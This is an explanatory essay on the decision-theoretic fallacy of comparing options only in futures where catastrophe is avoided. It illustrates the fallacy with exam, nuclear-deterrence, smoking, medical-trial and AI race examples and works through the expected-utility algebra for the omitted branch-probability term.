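# The fallacy of conditioning on worlds where your choice seems to matter

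## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

The fallacy of conditioning on worlds where your choice seems to matter is a mistake people make when they face a possible catastrophe. They reason that nothing they do will have mattered if the catastrophe comes, so they should do whatever works out best if it does not. This inference fails when the choice itself changes how likely the catastrophe is. The fallacy plays a part in current arguments about how fast to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but it is much older than AI and easiest to see where the stakes are small.

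Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. Hardly anyone finds this argument convincing, but saying exactly what is wrong with it requires some vocabulary.

### Acts, states and expected utility

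In *Decision Theory*, a draft chapter of a textbook that came out in 2022, the philosopher Michael Titelbaum puts numbers on the student's situation:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 18 | −5 |
| Do not study | 20 | −3 |

The rows are acts, the options open to the person deciding. The columns are states, ways the world might be that, together with the act, determine the outcome. Each cell is an outcome, such as passing after a week of work, and its number is the outcome's utility, which is how much the student values it. Utility need not mean money or selfish advantage. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that people also care about others and that their utilities can reflect this. Every unit is worth the same, so going from −50 to −49 is as welcome as going from 1 to 2. In this table, studying lowers the student's utility by two units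 whether he passes or fails, and failing lowers it by much more.

A probability here is a degree of confidence from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). The student's case requires conditional probabilities, which are probabilities of one thing given another. The probability of passing given studying, written P(pass | study), is the probability that he studies and passes divided by the probability that he studies. The probability of passing given that he does not study is a separate number, presumably lower, and the table includes neither.

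Expected utility brings the two ingredients together. For each act, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act, and add up the results:

EU(study) = P(pass | study) × 18 + P(fail | study) × (−5)

EU(do not study) = P(pass | do not study) × 20 + P(fail | do not study) × (−3)

The name is a little misleading, as Schwarz says, because nobody need expect the value that comes out. The "expected" result of throwing a die is 3.5, which no die can show. It is a weighted average, and the standard advice in decision theory is to choose the act for which it is highest. (Letting the weights differ from act to act was Richard Jeffrey's change to an earlier theory of Leonard Savage's, which gave each state a single probability.)

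The student instead compared the outcomes one column at a time. He saw that 20 beats 18 and −3 beats −5, and concluded that he shouldn't study. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another if it has a better outcome in every state. Reasoning from dominance is attractive because it seems to need no probabilities. If one act is better in every state, there seems to be no reason to find out which state we are in. This is most attractive when people can't agree on the probabilities, and catastrophes that have never happened before are the extreme case.

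The shortcut is often sound. Titelbaum's first example of a decision is whether to take an umbrella, and taking one does not alter the chance of rain. Someone who would rather have an umbrella in both rain and sun can take one without checking the forecast. Passing an exam, however, is an act-dependent state, meaning that its probability differs according to which act the student chooses. The table doesn't show this dependence, since all four cells describe things that could happen. It has no column for the one case in which studying is worth the trouble, where the student would pass if he studied and fail if he did not. That case is split between the top left and bottom right cells, which the student never compares with each other.

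### The argument step by step

Titelbaum finds the same mistake in Shakespeare, this time with lives at stake. Before the battle of Agincourt the Earl of Westmoreland wishes aloud for ten thousand more men. Henry V answers that if the English are to die, there are already enough of them for their country to lose, and if they are to live, then the fewer they are, the more honour there is for each. He does not want one man more. It is a fine speech, and it passes over the fact that ten thousand extra soldiers might have had some bearing on whether the English lived or died. (That they won does not repair the reasoning.)

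Henry's dilemma already has the shape of the arguments about catastrophe. Call the possible futures in which the catastrophe happens the catastrophe branch, and those in which it does not happen the safe branch. The argument then runs:

1. Either the catastrophe will happen or it will not.
2. If it happens, the outcome is equally bad whichever act we choose.
3. If it does not happen, act A has a better outcome than act B.
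4. So A does at least as well as B in both branches, and better in one of them.
5. So we should choose A.

For the student, not studying was better even in the column where he failed. Here the acts tie in the catastrophe branch, so A does not strictly dominate B. Titelbaum calls the principle that covers ties weak dominance, and notes that it fails in the same circumstances as the strong one. Because line 2 states this tie, people stop discussing the catastrophe branch and attend only to line 3. They are then making a conditional comparison, which ranks acts only by how well they turn out within one branch. They can argue at length, and sensibly, about which act makes for the better safe branch without anyone asking which act makes the safe branch more likely.

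Line 1 is a truism, line 2 is plausible if the catastrophe is bad enough, and line 3 is often correct because caution usually means giving something up. Line 4 follows from these three. The error is in the step from 4 to 5, which is valid only if choosing A does not make the catastrophe more likely than choosing B would. People who use the argument seldom state this condition, and whether it holds is the point in dispute in the cases that matter most.

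Since the fault is in the inference, the conclusion may still be true. Schwarz rejects the student's table except when the student is certain that studying makes no difference to the result. A student who is certain of that, and right, should take the evening off. So should a student whose chances would improve too little to justify the effort; Weirich favours studying only if the better chance of passing makes up for the work. Showing that someone has committed this fallacy therefore does not show that they chose the wrong act. To settle that question, they still need to estimate how much the act changes the probability of the outcome.

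### Three forms of the argument

In the debate about AI, a race means developing AI faster and less cautiously to be ahead of a rival. A frontier laboratory builds AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. People in this debate use the argument in three forms, which go wrong in somewhat different places.

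"Assume we survive, then do what is best" is just the conditional comparison. It sounds like ordinary planning, and part of its appeal is that "assume we survive" can mean two things. The 2018 forum post *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* separates the two meanings with an example about a forecast rather than a choice. Alice thinks that, if nothing else intervened, artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next hundred years. She thinks the same of a nuclear war that would end civilisation, and whichever comes first prevents the other. If Alice imagines that nuclear war cannot happen, her median date for the AI is 50 years away. If she keeps the possibility of war but looks only at the futures in which the AI arrives first, the median falls to about 29 years. (The post gives 33, which is the mean.)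 The median falls even though nothing has sped up the AI's development, because the later the AI would arrive, the more likely it is that a war comes first. Excluding the futures in which the war comes first therefore removes mostly late arrivals.

A person choosing between a cautious act and a hasty one can assume there is no danger and compare the two on that basis. Or they can accept that the danger is real but consider only the futures in which people survive, which means comparing the typical result of caution with the luckier results of haste. Either way, the comparison leaves out the futures in which haste leads to disaster.

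In races, the argument takes the form "It will happen whatever we do, so we should be the ones." Here the speaker does supply the missing premise, that the catastrophe or the dangerous technology is coming regardless. That premise can be a serious claim about what rivals would do, or it can be fatalism. The philosopher Michael Dummett shows how to tell them apart in *Bringing About the Past* (1964), using an argument that was popular in London during the bombing. When the siren sounds and someone sets off for the shelter, the fatalist says that either a bomb is going to kill you or it is not. If it is, your precautions will be ineffective, and if it is not, they are superfluous, so there is no point in taking them. Some Londoners applied this to individual bombs, saying that each one either had your number on it or did not.

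Dummett accepts the fatalist's opening line. He even accepts, on a loose reading of "if", that "you will not be killed" implies "if you take no precautions, you will not be killed". But on that reading an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. If someone does go to the shelter, then "if they take no precautions, they will live" and "if they take no precautions, they will die" are both true, because they do take precautions. The second sentence, together with the fact that they live if they do go, is what Dummett means by calling the precautions effective. So the fatalist cannot conclude from the first sentence that the shelter was useless, since the person may survive because they went.

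The same difference exists between "someone will build this" and "someone will build this whatever we do". A laboratory may correctly predict that a dangerous system will exist in five years, and it may be right because it is going to build that system itself. Only the second claim supports joining a race, and it requires evidence about what other laboratories would do if this one held back.

Ancient philosophers called this form of reasoning the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. In Cicero's example in *De Fato*, a patient is fated either to recover or not to recover, and the argument concludes that there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero reports that the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but still thought the argument was a trick. Chrysippus held that some facts are simple. If fate has settled the day of Socrates's death, he will die that day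 whatever he does. Other facts are joined to further facts. Laius cannot have a son Oedipus without sleeping with a woman, and Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Recovery may likewise be joined to the doctor's visit, with both fated. The distinction does not require a belief in fate, and even someone who thinks the future is already fixed has to ask whether an event is like the date of Socrates's death or like Milo's wrestling match.

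Some people who work on alignment reason that if the problem is hard we are doomed, so we should assume it is easy. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *continue working on hard alignment don't give up*, describes this reasoning in order to oppose it. By "hard" alignment the post means the problem as pessimists see it, in which powerful AI systems will by default pursue things that people do not care about and destroy everything of value along the way. By "easy" alignment it means any view on which some of those assumptions are wrong and a good result is easier to reach or more likely by default. According to the post, some people have begun to "play their outs". In card games, an out is a remaining event that would still let a player win, and a player with a bad hand may bet as though the one saving card were on its way. The post recommends instead multiplying the probability that the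 problem is hard by the value that work could secure in that case, and comparing the result with the same product for the case in which it is easy.

This form is better than the student's reasoning in one respect. The difficulty of alignment, like rain or the order of the card player's deck, doesn't depend on the choice being made. The mistake is treating "hard" as if it meant "doomed". If alignment is hard, a catastrophe may be very likely, but how likely can still depend on what people do. A researcher who drops the hard version of the problem because it is hopeless has mistaken a low chance of success for no chance.

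## Testing whether the act changes the chance of catastrophe

The argument that nothing a person does will matter if the catastrophe comes relies on an implicit decision table. The first test is to write out the table, with acts as rows and states as columns, and check whether each state's probability is the same under every act. If so, a dominant act is better, and no estimates are needed. If any state's probability depends on the act, comparing outcomes one column at a time doesn't show which act is better. The probabilities in each row add up to one, so an act that makes the catastrophe less likely must make some other state more likely.

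Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* uses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick to show that a dominant act can be the worse choice. Act 1 yields 10 in one state and 4 in the other, while act 2 yields 8 and 3, so act 1 dominates. But suppose that doing act 1 makes the state where it yields 4 almost certain, and doing act 2 makes the state where it yields 8 almost certain. The person is then in effect choosing between 4 and 8, so act 2 is better.

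### From Savage's formula to Jeffrey's

Savage's theory, published in 1954, uses the same probabilities in every row:

EU(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂) + …

Here u(A, S₁) is the utility of doing A in state S₁. In the umbrella example in Titelbaum's *Decision Theory*, getting wet is worth −10, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is worth −1, and the other two outcomes are worth 0. Using a 0.3 chance of rain for both acts, the expected utility is −0.7 for taking the umbrella and −3 for leaving it.

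Dominance follows almost immediately from this formula. Because the probabilities are the same for both acts, subtracting B's score from A's gives P(S₁) × [u(A, S₁) − u(B, S₁)], plus a term of the same form for each other state. If A has the better outcome in every state, every bracket is positive, so A scores higher whatever the probabilities are. If the probabilities differ between the acts, the terms can't be grouped this way and the proof fails.

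Savage knew this and required acts and states to be independent of each other. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain that an act in his system is formally a function that assigns a consequence to each state, much as a betting slip assigns a payout to each horse, so an act has no way to alter a state. The theory also applies to a race that has already finished, as long as the bettor hasn't heard the result. In Savage's example of good reasoning, a businessman would buy a certain property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys it. (Savage meant this to illustrate his "sure-thing principle", though Pawitan and Lee think it fits dominance better.) The businessman is right because his purchase will not change who wins.

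Jeffrey's change, in 1965, was to replace P(S) with P(S | A), as in the student's sums:

EU(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂) + …

The person deciding now needs two tables, one of utilities and one of probabilities. Jeffrey's example is a dinner guest choosing a wine without knowing whether the host will serve chicken or beef. White wine is worth 1 with chicken and −1 with beef; red is worth 0 with chicken and 1 with beef. The guest suspects that the host will wait to see the bottle, so he assigns a probability of 0.75 to chicken if he brings white and 0.75 to beef if he brings red. White then scores 0.5 and red scores 0.75. If he had used the 0.75 for chicken with both wines, red would have scored only 0.25 and he would have wrongly brought white. Neither wine dominates here, so using the same probabilities for every act can lead to the wrong choice even when no option dominates.

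When the act makes no difference to the state, P(S | A) equals P(S), the two formulas agree, and dominance is reliable again. Jeffrey's formula reflects any correlation between act and state, even one the act does not cause. Philosophers disagree about whether it should, mostly over Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the choice. Arming a country or calling a doctor affects the result through ordinary causes, and in such cases both sides normally use the same probabilities.

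### The nuclear example

The first chapter of Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* has a section titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy", and his example of the fallacy is an argument for nuclear disarmament. In the version in Titelbaum's *Decision Theory*, a nation is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons and knows that its rival will follow its lead. War is worse if both sides have the weapons. Peace is better if neither does, since there can be no nuclear accidents. Here are the utilities, with the probabilities that an advocate of deterrence might assign:

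| | Utility in war | Utility in peace | P(war given act) | P(peace given act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Disarming is better by 50 in war and better by 50 in peace, so it dominates. Jeffrey's formula gives the opposite ranking:

EU(arm) = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10

EU(disarm) = 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30

An act can do worse than its alternative in every column and still be better overall. The same thing happens in baseball statistics. David Justice had a higher batting average than Derek Jeter in both 1995 and 1996, but Jeter's average over the two years combined was higher, because both men hit better in 1996 and a much larger share of Jeter's at-bats than of Justice's came that year. *Decision Theory* points out that arming is better than disarming in the same way. Arming is much more likely to lead to peace, and even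 an armed peace, at 0, is better than a war without nuclear weapons, at −50.

The probabilities 0.1 and 0.8 are the advocate's estimates, and other people would choose different ones. With these utilities, arming scores −100 times the chance of war if armed, and disarming scores 50 minus 100 times the chance of war if disarmed. Arming therefore scores higher only if disarming would raise the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. The advocate thinks it would raise it by 70. Someone who thinks disarming would raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.5 agrees that the weapons deter war and that the dominance argument is invalid, but should still prefer to disarm, because disarming scores 0 and arming scores −10.

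A supporter of disarmament can also try to rescue the dominance argument itself. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post about Jeffrey's book, quotes the extra premise Jeffrey thought the argument needed, that the probabilities of the states are "the same, no matter which act is performed". The supporter could grant that nuclear weapons make a deliberate attack less likely but add that they make an accidental war more likely by the same amount. If the chance of war is 0.3 either way, disarming has an expected value of 20, compared with −30 for not disarming, and the 50-point advantage is the same at any other shared probability. The argument is then valid, but it depends on a claim about how often accidents lead to war.

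### Redrawing the states

Another way to repair a table that fails the test is to find different columns. Schmidtz and Wright do this for smoking. Let K be the pleasure of smoking and M the much greater value of not getting cancer. A smoker looking for an excuse might draw this table:

| | You won't get cancer | You will get cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | M | 0 |
| Smoke | M + K | K |

Smoking dominates, for the same reason that staying out of the air-raid shelter does. The following table describes the same choice:

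| | Smoking doesn't cause cancer | Smoking causes cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | M | M |
| Smoke | M + K | K |

One person's decision to smoke has no effect on whether smoking causes cancer in general, so these columns pass the test. Smoking also no longer dominates. The redrawn table doesn't settle what to do, but it shows that the choice depends on whether smoking causes cancer. M is now the value of facing only the background risk of cancer that everyone runs. If c is the probability that smoking causes cancer, smoking scores (1 − c) × M + K and not smoking scores M, so smoking is worthwhile only if c × M is less than K. If M is a thousand times K, c must be below one in a thousand.

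The nuclear table can be redrawn too, with columns for the different ways in which war might depend on the choice:

| | War either way | War only if we disarm | War only if we arm | Peace either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | −50 | 50 | 50 |

Disarming is better in three of these columns and worse in the one where deterrence works, which was missing from both the original table and the student's. The deterrence advocate's beliefs fit the new table if, for example, the four columns have probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0 and 0.2. Savage's formula, with one probability per column, then gives −10 for arming and −30 for disarming, as Jeffrey's did.

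The choice of columns can therefore create or remove dominance. Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* describes redrawing them in the opposite direction. Someone who might gain $1,000 by work or by theft, and who would rather not be a thief, can split "gains $1,000" into "gains it by work" and "gains it by theft". With enough splitting, the value of a state no longer depends on the act. The acts then differ only in the probabilities they give to the states, so dominance cannot rank them.

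Columns that pass the test may be hard to find, however. According to *Decision Theory*, Jeffrey worried that people might face decisions in which they could not identify states independent of their acts, and this was one reason to want a formula that did not require such states. "War only if we disarm" describes what would happen under two different acts, and a nation can only do one of them. If it arms and stays at peace, it can't tell from the peace alone whether the weapons kept it. Vaguer headings, such as "The rival is hostile", are easier to apply but may fail the test, because arming could make the rival hostile. The table also grows quickly. With two acts and two possible results it needs four columns, and each further act doubles the number, so five acts would need thirty-two.

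Schmidtz and Wright think that people who cannot rule out an effect of the act on the state can reasonably go on using probabilities conditional on the act. They claim only that this is "not obviously mistaken". Even so, it means that ignorance about an act's effects doesn't justify using dominance. Anyone who wants to skip the probabilities has to give a reason for thinking the states are independent of the act.

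### Moral hazard

Economists have long studied act-dependent states under the name of moral hazard. In the standard example, an insurer bases its terms on the frequency of house fires and offers very generous compensation. Its customers then become careless, or even burn down their own houses, so fires become more frequent than the insurer assumed. The economist Jacques Drèze began treating this as a problem for decision theory in 1961.

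In the usual model, as Sinander (2024), in *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard*, sets it out, a worker chooses a level of effort e. The effort costs C(e) and gives each level of output s a probability P_e(s). If u(w(s)) is the utility of the pay for output s, the worker chooses the effort that makes

−C(e) + the sum over s of P_e(s) × u(w(s))

as large as possible. The subscript on P_e does the job of the condition in Jeffrey's P(S | A). Drèze studied the special case in which effort costs nothing.

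Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, shows that Savage's framework can at least describe how people bet in such cases, although philosophers and economists often say it cannot handle them. In one example, a manager can recommend for or against the promotion of a colleague's employee, and so can move its probability anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. If the manager cares only about expected money, a bet paying $100 if the promotion goes through is worth $75, because the manager will push for it. A bet paying $100 if it falls through is also worth $75, because the manager will push against it. With a fixed probability, the two values would have to add up to $100. Baccelli represents such a bettor within Savage's framework by using a set of probabilities and taking, for each bet, the one that gives the highest expected utility. Savage's requirement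 still applies when someone uses his own formula, with its single probability per state, to decide what to do.

Sinander also distinguishes optimism from overconfidence, which are easy to confuse. Optimistic people expect better results than they should, whereas overconfident people overestimate how much they can influence the results. Fatalism is the opposite of overconfidence, because fatalists underestimate their influence. A Londoner who ignored the siren might have accurately estimated how many people the bombs were killing and underestimated only how much a shelter would help.

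### The idle argument and its replies

The idle argument, that there is no point in calling a doctor when you are sick, fails the test in the same way as the student's table, because its columns are "you will recover" and "you will not". Cicero states it first in terms of fate and then without mentioning fate. In the second version, if it has been true from all eternity that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. Both versions lead to the same conclusion, so the mistake can't come from believing in fate.

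In the table's terms, Chrysippus's reply is that recovery may be likely in the row where the patient calls the doctor and unlikely in the row where he does not. Recovery therefore fails the test, unlike the day of Socrates's death, which has the same probability whatever he does.

The philosopher Carneades was not satisfied with this. By Cicero's account, he argued that if prior causes bound all events together, nothing would be in our power, but some things are, so not everything happens by fate. This argument is simpler, but a convinced fatalist will reject the premise that anything is in our power. Chrysippus's argument doesn't need that premise. Even if fate decides who calls a doctor, a patient who calls one may still be more likely to recover, and that is enough to make the visit worthwhile.

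Dummett granted the wartime fatalist that you are either going to be killed in the raid or not. Some philosophers would not grant this, because they hold that statements about the future are not yet true or false. Dummett thought this was no help, because the fatalist could say instead that the statement "you will be killed" will either become true or become false, and carry on as before. He also accepted that if you are going to be killed, any precautions you take will be ineffective. He objected only to the claim that a survivor's precautions are superfluous. Arguments about catastrophe are weak at the same step. It may be true that nothing anyone did will have helped in the catastrophe branch, but parts of the safe branch may be safe only because someone took precautions.

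Refuting the fatalist does not show that any particular precaution works. Dummett imagines a tribe whose young men go on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and spend two days coming home. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave. We might tell him that by the fifth day they have already been brave or they have not, so the rest of the dancing is pointless. Logic alone doesn't defeat him, because he can reply, as we did to the fatalist, that perhaps they were brave because he was going to go on dancing. Dummett suggests challenging him to dance after he has heard that the men were cowards, to see whether the dancing and the bravery really go together. Someone who recommends a shelter, or a nuclear arsenal, likewise needs evidence that it changes the chance of catastrophe.

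Nobody can set this challenge for a future event, because they would have to find an occasion on which the event is not going to happen and then try to bring it about. But Dummett concludes from the attempt that if I can predict from causal laws that something will not happen, I cannot consistently believe that I am able to make it happen. Predictions that rest on my own intentions are different, since I can change my mind. So when people say that a catastrophe is certain, the implications depend on what that certainty rests on. If the catastrophe would come whatever anyone did, they have no act to recommend for preventing it. If it is certain only because of what they and others intend to do, its probability still depends on their choices, and the catastrophe column fails the test.

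## Calculating what the comparison leaves out

To judge whether a better safe branch is worth an added danger, we must measure both in the same units, which takes a few lines of algebra.

### The two terms

Take two acts, a and b. Let s_a be the chance of the safe branch if we choose a, v_a the average utility of the outcomes in that branch, and c the utility of the catastrophe. Define s_b and v_b in the same way. Jeffrey's formula gives

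EU(a) = s_a × v_a + (1 − s_a) × c

and the same for b with its own numbers. Subtract b's score from a's, then add and subtract s_a × v_b, and the difference falls into two parts:

EU(a) − EU(b) = s_a × (v_a − v_b) + (s_a − s_b) × (v_b − c)

The within-branch term, s_a × (v_a − v_b), comes from how good the safe branch is under each act. The branch-probability term, (s_a − s_b) × (v_b − c), comes from how likely each act makes that branch. Someone who makes the conditional comparison checks only whether v_a is larger than v_b. This gives the sign of the within-branch term but not its size, and leaves out the branch-probability term.

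Suppose the choice is between a fast plan and a slow one, and the catastrophe is worth 0:

| | Chance of safe branch | Utility in safe branch | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 0.80 | 100 | 80 |
| Slow plan | 0.90 | 90 | 81 |

The fast plan is better by 10 in the safe branch and no worse in the catastrophe branch, so the conditional comparison favours it. But the safe branch occurs only 80% of the time under the fast plan, so the within-branch term is +8. The fast plan also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing 90, which makes the branch-probability term −9. The two terms sum to −1, so the slow plan is better by 1 overall.

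Economists use the same split for outcomes such as hours worked, which are zero for many people. Angrist (2001), in *Estimation of Limited Dependent Variable Models With Dummy Endogenous Regressors*, credits it to McDonald and Moffitt (1980). Their version multiplies the within-branch difference by s_b and the difference in chances by v_a, which makes the terms here +9 and −10, still a total of −1. So there is no single correct figure for how much of the difference is due to safety, but each term has the same sign in both versions as long as both safe outcomes are better than the catastrophe.

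Rearranging the formula gives a break-even rule. If b's safe branch is better than the catastrophe, a is the better act when

(v_a − c) / (v_b − c) > s_b / s_a

The left side is the value of a's safe branch divided by the value of b's, with both values measured relative to the catastrophe. The right side is the chance of safety under b divided by the chance under a. For the two plans, these ratios are about 1.11 and 1.125, so the slow plan is slightly better. The fast plan would be better only if its safe branch were worth more than 101.25. The rule uses only the ratio of the two chances, which helps when people disagree about the overall danger but agree that, say, the slow plan raises the chance of safety by an eighth.

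In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies a rule of this kind to AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without such AI. If its launch goes well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, then launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%. This calculation avoids the fallacy because it includes the chance of catastrophe. The limit is high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33%.

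Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and warns in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall verdict would have to include other factors. If future generations count, a world without superintelligence could also contain a great many of them, and the ratio of 35 to 1 might shrink drastically. The 97% limit also compares launching now with never launching, rather than with waiting a year. At a constant death rate, a life expectancy of 40 years means that about one person in 40 dies each year, so a year's delay loses about 2.5% of the value of success. By the break-even rule, waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 80% to more than about 82%. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, but it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow to reduce it.

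### How bad the catastrophe is

Zero has no special meaning on a utility scale. We could add 1,000 to every number in the table and the slow plan would still win by 1. What matters is how far the catastrophe lies below the safe outcomes. Here are the same two plans with different values for it:

| Utility of catastrophe | Fast plan | Slow plan | Safe-branch utility at which the fast plan breaks even |
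|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 86 | 95 |
| 10 | 82 | 82 | 100 |
| 0 | 80 | 81 | 101.25 |
| −100 | 60 | 71 | 113.75 |
| −1,000 | −120 | −19 | 226.25 |

If 0 stands for a future with nothing of value, the negative rows are futures worse than nothing, such as those with a great deal of suffering. Each additional 100 units of badness raises the bar for the fast plan by 12.5. As c falls, (v_a − c) / (v_b − c) approaches 1, and eventually almost any difference in safety outweighs the difference between the plans' good outcomes. Conversely, people who think the "catastrophe" would leave something worth having can favour the fast plan while agreeing with its opponents about every probability.

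The formula assumes that the catastrophe is equally bad under both acts. If it isn't, we have to add (1 − s_a) × (c_a − c_b) and use c_b in the branch-probability term. In the nuclear example, disarming instead of arming gains 10 because peace is better, gains 40 because war is less destructive, and loses 70 because war is more likely. The sum is −20, which is the expected value of disarming (−30) minus that of arming (−10).

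### How likely the safe branch is

Looking only at the safe branch still leads to the right choice if the act with the better safe branch is more dangerous by a small enough margin. If the slow plan has a 0.90 chance of safety and catastrophe has a value of 0, the fast plan is better as long as its chance of safety is above 0.81, or less than nine percentage points below the slow plan's.

That allowance shrinks as the outlook gets worse. If the slow plan has a 20% chance of safety, the fast plan can give up only two points, and if the slow plan has a 2% chance, only a fifth of a point. If the chances are 10% for the fast plan and 20% for the slow one, the same ten-point gap as before, the expected utilities are now 10 and 18. People who think a catastrophe is nearly certain are the most tempted to plan only for the safe branch, but the value within that branch counts least for them because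 it is multiplied by the small chance of reaching it.

The opposite mistake is to compare only the chances of survival. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make the long-term future go well, treats the value of the future as roughly S × F in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best that is feasible. If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising F by one percentage point adds eight times as much value as raising S by one point. This doesn't show whether anyone can find actions that raise F, which Forethought considers the weakest part of the case.

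A difference in F, or in v, is also easy to misread. The fast plan's safe branch is worth 100 and the slow plan's is worth 90, but speed may not have improved any future. Suppose the futures that are safe under the fast plan are also safe under the slow one, and are still worth 100 each. The slow plan also saves another 10% of futures, which are worth only 10 each. The average value of its safe branch is therefore (0.80 × 100 + 0.10 × 10) / 0.90 = 90. The slow plan does at least as well as the fast one in every future and better in a tenth of them, but it looks worse when only the safe branches are compared.

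We have reason to expect rescued futures to be worse than average. In Forethought's illustration, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If a catastrophe would have happened without our intervention, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future we saved has an expected value of 1.9%, compared with an overall average of 10%. Among futures that avoid catastrophe, the average is about 12%, because well-run worlds survive more often. Anyone who values extra safety by the quality of futures that were safe anyway will therefore overvalue it.

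*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a LessWrong post, adds that when survival is improbable, the futures in which it happens tend to be strange. For example, terrorists may have destroyed the data centres, or civilisation may have collapsed and most human knowledge been lost. A policy designed for ordinary conditions could be useless or harmful in such a world, so the value of each act in the safe branch becomes hard to estimate when people most want to rely on it.

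### Comparing only the survivors

Medical statisticians face the same problem in many trials, when patients die before anyone can measure their quality of life. They call this truncation by death and distinguish it from missing data, because a dead patient has no quality of life to record. In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (2006), the statistician Donald Rubin recounts that he first encountered it in the early 1990s, while advising the drug company Amgen on a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The trial was to measure patients after two years, but many died before then.

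Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 patients to treatment and 100 to no treatment. Of the untreated patients, 50 survive, with a mean quality of life of 8 out of 10. Of the treated patients, 80 survive, with a mean of 7. Among survivors, treatment seems to lower quality of life by one point. But if death counts as 0, the average over all 100 patients in each group is 4 without treatment and 5.6 with it. In the terms used above, going untreated gains 0.5 points from the higher average among survivors and loses 2.1 from the lower chance of survival.

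The drop from 8 to 7 doesn't even show that treatment lowers anyone's quality of life. Perhaps the 50 patients who would have lived anyway average 8.5 with treatment, and the other 30 are frail people whom it kept alive, averaging 4.5, which makes the overall average 7. In that case, treatment adds half a point for the people who would have survived regardless, and including the frail survivors lowers the average by a point and a half. A footnote in *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) gives the general formula for separating these effects.

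Frangakis and Rubin proposed a way round this in 2002. They sorted patients by what would happen to them under each option, which the treatment cannot change. Rubin illustrates it with an invented drug and a quality-of-life score:

| Share of patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Live, 900 | Live, 700 |
| 40% | Live, 600 | Die |
| 20% | Die | Live, 800 |
| 20% | Die | Die |

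The drug raises the quality-of-life score by 200 for the "always-survivors" in the top row, the only patients with a score in both columns. This is the survivor average causal effect, the average effect of treatment on people who would live either way. Comparing all survivors makes the drug seem to lower quality of life, since they average 700 with it and 750 without it. The drug also raises survival from 40% to 60%, and Rubin concludes that it is better for this population.

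### Why the survivor effect does not settle the choice

In a real trial nobody can see which row a patient belongs to. Suppose, in the example with 100 patients in each group, that treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* explains that the untreated survivors must then all be always-survivors. About 50 of the 80 treated survivors should be always-survivors too. Those 50 average 5.2 if the 30 patients saved by treatment average 10, and they average 10 if the 30 average 2. Without treatment the always-survivors average 8, so the effect on them could be anything from −2.8 to +2. Even an ideal randomised experiment cannot identify effects of this kind without further assumptions, and Angrist admits that he often finds it unclear why people want to estimate them.

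Knowing the effect exactly would not be enough either, because it leaves out everyone whose survival depends on the treatment. Rubin considers a version of the table with four groups of equal size. Half the patients survive under each option, and he still prefers the drug because it helps the always-survivors. He objects that scoring death as 0 would make the drug look useless and would mix value judgements with facts. But the same number of people die either way, so any score for death gives the same tie, as long as it is the same for everyone. The always-survivors' gain of 200 is cancelled out because the people the drug saves score 600, while the people it kills would have scored 800. Rubin's objection is stronger if doctors will later give the drug to healthier patients, most of whom would survive with or without it.

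A patient deciding on treatment has to allow for being in any of the groups. *The survival-incorporated median versus the median in the survivors* (Xiang, Bosch and Lok, 2021) gives an example where this matters. Without treatment, 44% of patients die, 26% survive with poor cognitive scores and 30% survive with good ones. With treatment, the figures are 20%, 45% and 35%. Among always-survivors, 30 out of 56 have good scores without treatment, but only 24 out of 56 do with it. Someone who knew they were an always-survivor might sensibly refuse treatment, but for a patient who doesn't know, treatment improves the chances both of surviving and of surviving with a good score. People who say "assume we survive" are reasoning as if they knew they were always-survivors.

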